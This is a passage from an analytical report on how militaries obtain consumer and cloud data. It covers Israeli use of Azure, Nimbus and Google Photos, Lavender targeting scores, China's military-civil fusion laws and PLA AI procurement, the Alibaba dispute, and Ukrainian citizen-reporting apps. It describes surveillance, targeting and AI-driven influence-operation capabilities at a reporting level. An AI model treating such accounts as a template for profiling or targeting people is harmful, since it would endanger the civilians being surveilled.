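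The replacement has two parts. In September 2026 the Pentagon invited the largest cloud companies to bid by 6 October for JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace Core, a contract worth up to $21.6 billion over as long as ten years. The Pentagon expects to award a companion contract, Premier, in the third quarter of 2027. Premier is meant for other software suppliers, smaller cloud companies and small businesses. Officials wanted it because other cloud buyers in the department were using outside companies' software that JWCC did not offer.

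These contracts cover computing capacity and software, and the published descriptions do not mention any sale of the providers' customer records. In an October opinion article, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) argue that because the military mostly rents its AI, it has limited ability to control and oversee the models and data pipelines that guide its operations. The military can't fully inspect how a rented model works, and the provider can't see how the military uses it.

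Toh and Mullins also write that the Maven Smart System holds data from brokers and the open web. If so, consumer records may already be in the Pentagon's main targeting software. But Toh and Mullins cite no document for this, and brokers also sell data other than consumer records.

### Project Nimbus

There is more public evidence about Israel's cloud contracts, partly because so many documents have leaked. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. The finance ministry said the contract's customers would include the defence establishment. The companies agreed to build data centres in Israel, which makes it harder for foreign regulators to reach the data.

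Google has repeatedly described Nimbus as work for ministries that agree to its terms of service, and as "not directed at" sensitive or classified military work related to weapons or intelligence. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) cites a 63-page overview on the Israeli government's contracting website. According to the overview, only an "adjusted" set of terms applies, and the government may use any service in the companies' catalogues. This is strong evidence that Google's standard terms do not govern the contract. The finance ministry treats the adjusted terms as confidential, so their content is unknown.

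Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their cloud services, even if Israel breaches their terms, according to leaked Israeli finance ministry documents that include a final version of the contract. The Guardian obtained the documents and investigated them with two Israeli-Palestinian outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. A company that restricted Israel's use would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. In the finance ministry's analysis, the only limits on Israel's use are that it may not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Officials had worried that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might push the companies to cut Israel off.

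The same documents describe a secret signal for cases where a foreign court orders a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbids it to tell the customer. The company would pay the Israeli government an amount based on the foreign country's dialling code, so 1,000 shekels would mean the United States (+1) and 3,900 would mean Italy (+39). If the order ruled out even this hint, the company would pay 100,000 shekels. Google and Amazon denied evading their legal obligations, but neither answered questions about whether it had ever used the signal. The finance ministry called the suggestion that Israel makes companies break the law "baseless".

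Google expected to have little control over how Israel used its cloud service. In January 2021, three months before it won the contract, its staff wrote in an internal report that it would have "very limited visibility" into that use. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) also describes plans for a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information they could not share with Google. A consultancy that Google hired to assess the deal advised it to withhold AI tools from the Israeli military, but according to The Intercept, the defence ministry got access to all of Google Cloud's AI tools. The EFF, an American digital rights group, notes that Google's 2022 documents list object tracking and face recognition among its cloud services.

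Israeli security sources confirmed that the military made heavy use of the infrastructure Google and Amazon built, though access to a tool doesn't prove that the army used it. In internal reports, Google described the Nimbus work for the defence ministry and the Shin Bet security service as unclassified, and mentioned a separate contract for classified work. Google did not answer The Intercept's questions about that second contract.

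### Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers

Microsoft lost the Nimbus competition but sold cloud services to the Israeli military under separate contracts. In August 2025 the Guardian, Local Call and +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. They relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence.

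According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of people it had already defined as suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a separate, customised area within Azure. Microsoft's engineers then worked with the unit every day to build it. With the extra space, the unit could keep everyone's calls and decide later whose to play back. An officer who had served in the West Bank said when the army lacked a good enough reason to arrest someone, it could look for one in the recordings.

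The leaked documents suggest that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The investigation equated the 11,500 terabytes with roughly 200 million hours of audio, which implies about 57 megabytes per hour, but could not establish how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that the intercepted calls took up about 8,000 terabytes. Ordinary telephone audio takes half the investigation's hourly figure or less, so 8,000 terabytes could hold more than 270 million hours of calls.

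Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. The sources are unnamed and describe their own service, and the published material includes no record linking a specific strike to a specific call.

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. One intelligence source doubted that Microsoft's Israeli staff could have missed the surveillance, since the unit had told them that it was running out of storage space and that the files were audio.

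The army first said its agreements with companies were legally supervised and it followed international law. After publication, it added that Microsoft was not helping it store or process data and never had. Microsoft's findings the following month make this denial hard to accept.

### Microsoft's review and partial cut-off

In May 2025, before the report on phone calls, Microsoft announced that two reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to examine the new allegations. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for one unit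 of the ministry.

The reviewers looked only at Microsoft's business records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents, and did not open the customer's files. Smith said the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. This suggests that those commitments kept Microsoft from checking the files, whether or not it had the encryption keys. A news report in SecurityWeek stated that the review had "determined" that Israel used the products for mass surveillance. Smith did not claim this. Microsoft confirmed Israel's use of its storage and AI services, but the evidence for what the files contained comes from the leaked documents and the Guardian's sources.

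Microsoft released its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June 2026, with its factual findings unchanged. The company promised stricter human rights checks before it signs national security contracts, closer oversight of employees with foreign security clearances, and an anonymous channel for staff to report concerns. The checks before signing matter most because a provider that won't open a customer's files has few ways to discover misuse later.

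It is also unclear how much Microsoft's headquarters knew. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary left in May 2026, after investigators had examined whether local managers had been open about the ministry's use of Azure. Globes relied largely on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to comment on its report. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that the final summary does not mention the departures.

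Microsoft still sells software, cloud services and AI services, including translation, to the ministry, and still works on Israel's cybersecurity. Unit 8200 reportedly moved its recordings out of the Netherlands soon after the August report and planned to transfer them to Amazon. By May 2026 defence units had also moved much of their other cloud work to Amazon and Google, according to estimates in Globes. The ministry and Microsoft reportedly wanted to renew their contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale.

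The cut-off therefore lost Microsoft business and delayed the unit somewhat, but there is no evidence that it led to the deletion of any calls. If the recordings did go to Amazon, the company that now holds them reportedly agreed not to suspend service. Amazon says it cannot see its customers' workloads.

### Google Photos in Gaza

The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Israel's Unit 8200 had also added a free consumer app, Google Photos, to a face recognition programme in Gaza that relied mainly on software from the Israeli company Corsight. Officers said they uploaded pictures of people they already knew about. The app could then find the same faces in other photos, even when only part of a face was visible. Google responded that the app groups similar faces in a user's pictures and does not identify strangers.

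Both descriptions can be true. The feature that lets a family label a cousin once and find her in its holiday albums also lets an army upload labelled photos of wanted people and pick them out of a crowd. The army supplied the names and pictures for Google's software to match.

The account in the Times rests on unnamed officers and describes the use of the app's software. Khlaaf's remark to Defense One that Israel was drawing on Google Photos should therefore not be read as evidence that the army searched other users' albums.

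### Lavender's inputs

The army could also use intercepted calls to rate people. Israel's Lavender system gave each person a score from 0 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, an intelligence officer told the Associated Press. The reported factors included family connections, whether relatives had been in detention, and intercepted phone calls. The Decoder's summary of this reporting adds that mistranslations and wrong entries in people's profiles could cause errors. An automatic translation service can therefore affect a target list even if nobody designed it for that purpose.

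The evidence about messaging data is weaker. In its 2024 report on Lavender, +972 Magazine quoted a book about AI that Sariel published in 2021. The book gave belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant as an example of a feature that could raise a person's score. It described such a system in general terms, so it does not establish what Lavender used, or how the army would learn who was in a group. Unit 8200 also had a separate system, "noisy message", which collected Palestinians' text messages and rated each one for danger.

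Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Lavender system had at one point flagged up to 37,000 people, and that staff approved its suggestions with little scrutiny in the first weeks of the war. One said a check often took about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted operators when flagged people returned to their family homes, which the air force then bombed, often at night.

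The Israeli military disputes that it had an automated kill list. It told the two outlets that such systems help analysts and do not replace human decisions. The disagreement is partly about whether a 20-second check counts as a decision. The army has not published Lavender's inputs or error rate, so the account of how it worked depends on the officers who spoke to reporters.

Intelligence sources say the unit used Azure to transcribe and translate calls and that the army could compare the results with its targeting systems. Some of those calls plausibly affected Lavender scores, but no public evidence traces any call from Microsoft's servers to a score.

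### Which way the data flowed

The Palestinians whose calls reached Azure were customers of phone companies, so their calls are consumer data. An intelligence agency intercepted the calls and then rented space from Microsoft to store them. This differs from the broker trade, in which companies collect the data and the military buys it from them.

The reporting on Azure, Nimbus and Google Photos contains no evidence that Microsoft, Google or Amazon gave the Israeli army their ordinary customers' emails, photo albums or files. US officials make that kind of allegation about Alibaba in China. A government can compel a cloud company to hand over customers' data, but a hosting contract alone does not give an army access to it.

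Rules on selling app data would not have stopped Unit 8200, because it did not buy the calls. Laws that apply to the company storing the calls might have more effect. Israel's justice ministry warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. The unit still stored most of the data in the Netherlands.

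## China's military-civil fusion and the evidence on user data

Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit but kept selling others to Israel's defense ministry. Many US officials doubt that a Chinese company could refuse the PLA in this way. They point to a national strategy called military-civil fusion and to laws that oblige companies to help the state. The strategy and the laws are public, but there is much less evidence that customers' data has reached the PLA, and its quality varies.

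### From integration to fusion

Chinese leaders have tried to connect the defence and civilian economies since the late 1970s. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy from Deng Xiaoping, who in 1978 encouraged state arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 put himself at the head of a commission to run it.

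Deng mainly wanted the arms industry to help the civilian economy. Xi also wants the PLA to draw on civilian companies and universities, both for their technology and because competition might improve an inefficient defence industry, so the government has made it easier for private firms to bid for military work.

Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, is close to what the planners of military-civil fusion had in mind. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two regional governments invested. The company then sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. This was one of the first known sales of a complete weapons system to the PLA by a company the state did not own. The case involved no customer data, and the same is true of much of military-civil fusion.

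Chinese officials have used the term "military-civil fusion" less in public in recent years. McFaul and colleagues do not know why, but they see no change in the government's goals.

### What the laws oblige companies to do

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they know about it. Intelligence agencies may also demand "necessary support, assistance or cooperation" from any relevant organisation or citizen, according to Du and Yu's (2020) summary in *China Laws Portal*. Article 16 allows intelligence officers, with approval, to inspect or take files and materials. The agencies covered include military intelligence bodies, the police and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy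 service.

Article 35 of the Data Security Law, in force since 2021, also obliges organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets governments requisition civilian resources once the state has ordered a mobilisation.

| Law | Who can make the demand | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law | Police, state security and military intelligence | At any time, for intelligence work | Support and cooperation; files and materials |
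| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Police and state security | To protect national security or investigate crime, after strict approval | Data |
| National Defence Mobilisation Law | Local governments, at the request of PLA units | After the state orders a mobilisation | Facilities, equipment, sites and other materials |

Of the three, only the intelligence law gives military staff power over a company's files in peacetime. A PLA unit that wanted shopping records for something other than intelligence work, such as training a model, would need a contract, another agency's help or informal pressure. It is unclear how freely the police and the PLA share what they collect. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, describes a clear legal divide between civilian and military security functions.

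Some commentators read China's intelligence law strictly and emphasize how little it rules out. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called its obligations ill-defined and open-ended. A bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that China's security laws give its government wider legal grounds for access to data held by American firms in China, and may compel those firms' Chinese employees to help its spies. McCarthy, a legal commentator, applied the strict reading to Alibaba in a November 2026 opinion piece, *Alibaba's U.S. Blacklisting Remains in Effect*, arguing that the company must help the state gather intelligence regardless of who regulates it.

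Others think foreigners read too much into the law. According to *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017), it was partly an attempt to catch up with other countries by putting in writing what they had organised decades earlier. In 2018 lawyers at Zhong Lun, a Chinese firm, told the US telecoms regulator that Chinese law did not let the government order Huawei to plant secret access points in its equipment. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that such limits do not meaningfully constrain the state. Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who runs the site China Law Translate, also argues that foreigners give the law too much weight. He thinks officials could pressure a company with or without it.

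Clarke and Daum argue against opposite camps, but both assume that the law's wording matters little. A narrow clause gives weak protection if no independent court will enforce it, and a broad clause adds little to the power of a government that already controls a company's licences. On either view, the law is good evidence that a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse a government request, but not that the government has made one.

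### What the PLA has bought

Contracts are better evidence. McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and checked a sample by hand. They found 3,789 bidders and 1,560 winners.

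They then looked up every organisation that had won at least two contracts, credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, and identified 338 suppliers. Of these, 243 were nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that report no state ownership. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010.

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Published value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
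| State-owned companies | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

(The number for state-owned companies is calculated from the contract values and the share of notices that gave a value.) Nontraditional vendors won nearly half of these suppliers' contracts but only about a quarter of the money. State firms such as China Electronics Technology Group, which won 90 contracts, dominate the larger projects. Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the time when they bid, compared with 63% for state firms, but this comparison is rough because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids.

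iFlytek Digital, the nontraditional vendor with the most contracts, won 20, including one for a speech processing and translation system and another for a decision-support system. Until 2021, it was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech recognition company whose dictation app is popular in China. Reports then indicated that iFlytek had sold its shares in the subsidiary, though the new owners included iFlytek executives. iFlytek also helped build the state's first mass automatic voice recognition system.

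Speech recognition software improves with recordings of many speakers, so users of iFlytek's consumer products may have contributed to the software the PLA bought. This is an inference from how such systems learn. The notices list a seller and a product, and no public record shows that a customer's voice recordings were used in a military system. The other vendors that McFaul and colleagues describe in detail make drones, satellite-image software and combat simulators, and none of them runs a large consumer platform.

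The study covers only what the PLA chose to publish, and some notices from early 2023 are missing. The notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, while the military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. Ownership data is self-reported, and McFaul and colleagues say that many of the vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. They left most single-contract winners unclassified. They also say they cannot tell whether fusion policy produced the new suppliers or China's technology sector simply grew.

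### What the PLA has asked for

Notices that invite bids usually include more detail about data than notices that announce winners, because the buyer has to describe the product. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, also from CSET, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in the same two years. They translated the requests with a language model, then read a large subset, going back to the Chinese text.

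Some PLA units wanted software to follow world events through "deep web crawling and big data mining". It would analyse news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension, and map events using location information from news reports, governments and commercial vendors. Other requests were for analysis of text that the PLA had bought or otherwise acquired. So the PLA expects to buy some of its information, as the Pentagon does. Probasco and colleagues do not describe a request for phone location records like those that American brokers sell.

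In a request much closer to consumer data, a unit wanted an AI tool to screen the online footprints of thousands of people by scanning several services in real time. The services included the microblog Weibo, the video app Douyin and WeChat Moments, where users of China's main messaging app post to their contacts. The unit also asked for phone numbers and traces of account registrations, to find people who gambled online, played games or used software that gets round China's internet controls. Another request was for equipment that could recover cloud data left behind by deleted apps and search a phone owner's WeChat and Alipay payments for signs of gambling.

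The people screened may have been soldiers, since gambling debts make a soldier easy to blackmail. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA could use the screening tool on its own personnel, though they could not rule out its use on civilians.

These requests suggest that China's internet companies do not simply open their databases to the PLA. A unit that could query WeChat's records directly would have less reason to pay for software that reads payments off a phone. But Moments posts are normally visible only to a user's contacts, so a tool that scans them would need the person's phone or account, a false contact, or help from WeChat's owner, Tencent. Units with better access would also be unlikely to mention it in a public notice.

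Many of the face recognition requests concern the security of military bases. Units asked for cameras that could recognise people in masks, and for a system that could identify a person with up to 97% accuracy from a picture taken 60 degrees to the side. One unit wanted terminals that could exchange information in real time with the police's mobile network. Another wanted storage for five million faces and five million vehicles, far more than any single base would need for its own staff. Some units asked for gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk.

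One request specified an error rate below one in 10 million. If this is the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people's faces, then with five million stored faces it could still turn up a wrong person about once in every two searches. Wrong matches become more frequent as the collection grows.

Foreigners' data appears mainly in requests for psychological warfare. One unit wanted a language model to gather "cognitive domain information" from the whole internet and analyse targets for influence operations. Another wanted to map people's social circles, group hierarchies and communication patterns, and simulate how a message would spread among them. A third asked for a library of video, audio, pictures and text in at least ten languages, which software could use to make deepfakes, fabricated recordings of real people. The requests would draw on much the same public posts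 that researchers used to identify forum users.

Probasco and colleagues could not establish whether any of these systems worked or whether the PLA adopted them. Budgets were often small and deadlines short, typically three to six months, which suggests that the projects were experiments. The researchers did not count requests by type, so a striking example may be rare. The documents are no longer online, and the researchers withheld references to individual ones because of their sensitivity, so outsiders cannot easily check the quotations.

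### The Zhenhua and GoLaxy leaks

Leaked files from two Chinese companies show similar products from the seller's side. Zhenhua Data, based in Shenzhen, compiled what it called the Overseas Key Information Database. In 2020 a copy reached Christopher Balding, an American academic who had taught in the city. Internet 2.0, an Australian cybersecurity firm, restored about 250,000 of its roughly 2.4 million records. The restored records covered politicians, military officers, diplomats, business people and their relatives, including about 52,000 Americans and 35,000 Australians.

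Most of the information came from public profiles on sites such as Twitter, Facebook and LinkedIn. The researchers estimated that between a tenth and a fifth of it had no obvious public source. Zhenhua had listed the PLA and the Communist Party among its customers. After the leak, a representative told the Guardian that the company only combined public data, denied ties to the government or military, and said that no database of two million people existed.

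GoLaxy grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described 399 pages of its internal documents. According to the documents, GoLaxy's software collects social media posts, builds a psychological profile of each target and uses a DeepSeek model to write messages tailored to that profile. The company had assembled data on 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures, and claimed to have worked with Chinese security and military bodies. GoLaxy told the New York Times that it relied mainly on open-source data, and denied running bot networks or doing psychological profiling.

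Both leaks are good evidence that Chinese companies scrape foreigners' social media on a large scale and look for state customers. They are weaker evidence that the military uses the data, because a company has reasons to exaggerate its connections in its own files, and neither leak established that a PLA unit had acted on a particular person's profile. Neither company needed fusion policy or the intelligence law to gather its data, since Clearview AI does something similar with faces in the United States.

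### BGI's prenatal tests

Medical data is harder to scrape. BGI, a gene-sequencing company in Shenzhen, sells a prenatal test that screens for Down's syndrome and other conditions by analysing fragments of the fetus's DNA in the mother's blood. Reuters reported in July 2021 that more than eight million women worldwide had taken the test, and that BGI had worked with the PLA to develop and improve it.

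Reuters based much of its account on published scientific papers, including at least a dozen joint studies by BGI and the PLA since 2010. BGI had kept leftover blood samples and genetic data for population research. It used a military supercomputer to reanalyse the data, looking for viruses and signs of mental illness in Chinese women, and for genetic differences in Tibetan and Uyghur women.

The papers are stronger evidence than either leak that a military institution had contact with customers' data, because they name both company and military researchers as authors. But their purpose was medical, and PLA hospitals treat patients and do research, as other armies' hospitals do. Reuters found no evidence that BGI had broken its privacy agreements with patients. BGI said it had developed the test itself and had never provided its data to Chinese authorities for national security or defence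 purposes.

Most of the research concerned women in mainland China, but Reuters found genetic data from more than 500 women, some of them outside China, in a state-funded gene bank in Shenzhen that BGI runs. How the PLA could use such data in a war remains speculative, and no source has documented a military use.

### The White House memo on Alibaba

The most direct allegation that a Chinese company gives customers' data to the PLA has the least public support. It concerns Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces and a large cloud business and develops the Qwen models. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo containing allegations that Alibaba provided technical support for Chinese military operations against American targets. The allegations also included giving the Chinese authorities and the PLA customers' internet addresses, wifi information and payment records,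 according to AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025). The passage quoted in Trivium China's *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025) also lists "different AI-related services".

The Financial Times could not independently verify the claims, and the White House has not published the basis for them. Alibaba called them "completely false" and blamed the memo on a "rogue voice" trying to undermine the trade deal President Trump had reached with China about two weeks earlier.

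Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, also denied the claims. According to AFP, he said Beijing would not make anyone collect or hand over data held abroad if doing so broke the law there. His statement does not cover data from foreign customers' purchases that is stored on servers in China.

American data brokers and network firms sell some of the kinds of data listed in the memo, such as wifi details and internet addresses. Payment records would link that data to a name. The allegation is technically plausible and fits what Chinese law permits, but outsiders cannot assess whether it is true.

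### Alibaba's listing and lawsuit

The Pentagon acted against Alibaba seven months later, on different published grounds. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it was adding Alibaba, the search company Baidu, the carmaker BYD and others to its list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list. *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (Frontado, 2026) reported the decision in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. The Pentagon had released a nearly identical list in February and then withdrawn it, according to DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026).

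The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives two reasons for the Pentagon's designation of Alibaba. The Pentagon found the company "indirectly affiliated" with the commission that manages China's state-owned companies. It also considered Alibaba a contributor to the defence industry through military-civil fusion, because of its affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Neither this entry nor Baidu's, which is identical apart from the name, mentions customers' data. In other entries the Pentagon went further, linking BGI to the PLA itself and the security software company Qihoo 360 to the Ministry of State Security.

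Alibaba sued the US Defense Department in San Jose, California, in late June. The company said it had no relationship with the state-assets commission and that every company operating in China, including American ones, must comply with the ministry's rules. "A regulator is not an affiliate," its lawyers wrote, according to ABC News' *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026). Alibaba also told a Chinese state newspaper that it was not part of any military-civil fusion strategy (Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026)).

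The ministry regulates telecoms, but McFaul and colleagues note that it also oversees the "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities that do research for the PLA and that won 114 of the AI contracts in their study. This explains why Congress treats a link to the ministry as a warning sign. It doesn't show that the ministry has the same relationship with an online marketplace as with a weapons laboratory.

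So far the courts have ruled only on a lobbying restriction related to the list. From 30 June, the Pentagon could not contract directly with listed companies, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). A related law barred the Pentagon from working with any company whose lobbyists also represented a listed one. All of Alibaba's lobbyists dropped the company, and in early July the judge gave it a temporary reprieve from that law (The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026)).

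On 26 October the judge ordered the government to stop enforcing the ban on lobbying for Alibaba while the case continues (*Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting*, Bloomberg, 2026). The company can hire lobbyists again but remains on the list (Baptista and Chen, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, Reuters, 2026). McCarthy confirmed a month later that the listing was still in effect.

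McCarthy thinks the rest of the lawsuit is almost certain to fail, because American judges leave decisions about foreign military threats to the executive. Two rulings in August 2026 make that prediction look too confident. An appeals court saw merit in drone maker DJI's argument that unclassified records did not support its listing, and told a lower court to reconsider. Another federal court temporarily blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a drug research company.

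A ruling for or against Alibaba would not show whether the memo's allegation is true. The published dispute is about whether Alibaba is affiliated with two state bodies, and unless the government introduces its intelligence, the court will have no reason to examine what happened to customers' records.

### Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen

Consumer data can also reach the PLA through a model trained on it. Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT from an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight model on about 100,000 military dialogues so that it could process intelligence and answer questions relevant to operational decisions.

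The researchers wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. They did not say how they measured this, and Reuters could not confirm that the PLA had put the chatbot into service. Meta said that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its terms, but the company had no practical way to take the weights back.

The paper documents a PLA institute adapting Llama, an American consumer company's model, but it is poor evidence that personal information reaches the military this way. The researchers wanted Llama's general command of language and supplied the military knowledge themselves. Any personal details Llama had memorised from the web came with it, but nothing suggests that the researchers looked for them.

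Chinese models have since made Llama less necessary. Probasco and colleagues found requests from 2023 and 2024 for models from DeepSeek, which was founded only in 2023. In October 2025 Reuters reported seeing a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Both companies publish model weights, so a military unit can download their models without a tender. The low count for Qwen is therefore weak evidence of how much the PLA uses it. It also doesn't support the claim that Alibaba itself supplies the PLA with AI services.

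A model's name doesn't always show its origin. In March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that a PLA hospital in central China was using DeepSeek's "R1-70B" model. DeepSeek made the version of R1 it released at that size by further training one of Meta's Llama models, so if the report gave the name correctly, the hospital was using a model derived from Meta's.

DeepSeek also has a consumer chatbot, whose privacy policy states that user data is stored in China. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that the company shared user information with China's surveillance apparatus and had supported the PLA. The official said that PLA procurement records mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, but did not publish evidence that the company shared user information. A tender for a downloaded model would not be evidence of this, because the developer need not receive any data, as with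 Llama.

### Compulsion compared with purchase

An American agency that buys phone records from brokers gets mostly location trails and web traffic without names. A state that can compel companies to hand over data can obtain records that are rarely for sale, such as private messages and individual payments. In China, those records usually identify the person, because the law requires people to register phone numbers and many online accounts under their real names. The state would mostly not need to match anonymous trails to people, which took American reporters some skill.

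Compulsion is also harder to detect than purchase, because a company's employees must keep secret any visit an officer makes under the intelligence law. The small number of documented cases in China is therefore weak evidence that compulsion is rare there.

The United States can also compel companies to hand over data, under Section 702 or with a warrant. American companies have sometimes resisted in open court. Apple refused in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's phone, and Microsoft fought a warrant for emails stored in Ireland as far as the Supreme Court. Chinese companies have fewer ways to resist, but they have not always complied. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a state-backed credit-scoring company. Ant, Alibaba's payments affiliate, began sharing such data with the central bank's credit system in 2021,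 after a regulatory crackdown.

That episode supports a middle position on fusion. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), objected to US officials who described it as a system in which every Chinese company must serve the PLA. They argued that the project was unfinished, that state arms makers and bureaucratic barriers were holding it back, and that it partly imitated the Pentagon's links with private technology firms. Emily Weinstein, then a CSET researcher, warned in *Foreign Policy* the same year against underestimating fusion.

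The newer contract data partly supports both sides. Hundreds of young companies sell AI to the PLA, as Weinstein would expect. But state firms receive most of the money, and many of the requests in the later study exclude bidders that have operated for less than three years. A government that could order any company to serve its military would have little need to invite bids on thousands of small contracts. The Chinese government could still order a company to hand over particular records, since seizing a copy of a database is much easier than making a reluctant company build a good weapon.

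## Ukraine, Russia and European states

Hundreds of thousands of people in Ukraine deliberately send information to the armed forces from their own phones. Chinese intelligence officers, by contrast, can demand records that people gave to companies for other reasons. Russia also relies on compulsion, while France and Britain mostly sign contracts with AI companies.

### Reporting drones and troops by phone

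Radar often misses Russia's Shahed attack drones because they are small and fly low, but their engines make a distinctive noise. The Ukrainian company Technari developed the phone app ePPO in 2022 so civilians could report the drones. A user who sees or hears one opens the app, chooses the type of target, points the phone towards it and presses a button. The phone adds its location.

One report to the ePPO app gives only a rough position. Its software uses several reports to estimate a target's route and tells air defence crews where the target will probably be in ten minutes, as its developer explained in Media Center Ukraine's *The ePPO app (electronic air defense forces app) will now notify users* (2023). For example, if people in one village hear a drone at 2.00 and people in a village 15 kilometres to the west hear the same drone at 2.05, it is flying west at 180 kilometres an hour and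 should be 30 kilometres further west by 2.15. Since August 2023 the app has also warned civilians near the predicted path.

Users had sent more than 4 million reports by December 2025, according to *Citizen Sensors* (2026), a Small Wars Journal essay on apps for reporting targets. More than 850,000 people have verified their identity through Diia, the Ukrainian government's app for public services. Verification discourages false reports, which could make the military waste an expensive interceptor. Each report contains only a location and the type of target.

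Ukrainians report ground troops mainly through chatbots on the messaging app Telegram. The SSU, Ukraine's security service, received more than 100,000 messages through its bot. Its staff checked them against their own intelligence, drone observations and satellite data, then passed the results to artillery units. The SSU credits the bot with helping to destroy hundreds of vehicles and kill several generals. This is the agency's own claim, and outsiders cannot separate the bot's contribution from that of the drones and satellites.

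The government's own chatbot is called eVorog, or "eEnemy". Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation and now defence minister, said 674,000 civilians had used it, according to Ukrinform's *Public intelligence*. TVP World's *Ukraine's 'eEnemy' chatbot vital for gathering intel on Russian troops* gives 660,000, but as the number of reports. One of the two articles has probably confused users with reports.

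These bots depend on Telegram, a private company. In April 2024 it blocked several of them, including military intelligence's, as LB.ua (2024), a Ukrainian news site, reported. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, had announced that it would block bots "that collect coordinates for targeted strikes". Military intelligence directed people to Signal, WhatsApp and email, and warned that Russians were creating bots with similar names. The Ukrainian bots were soon working again, so Telegram's rules interrupted the flow of data to the military only briefly.

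### What users agree to

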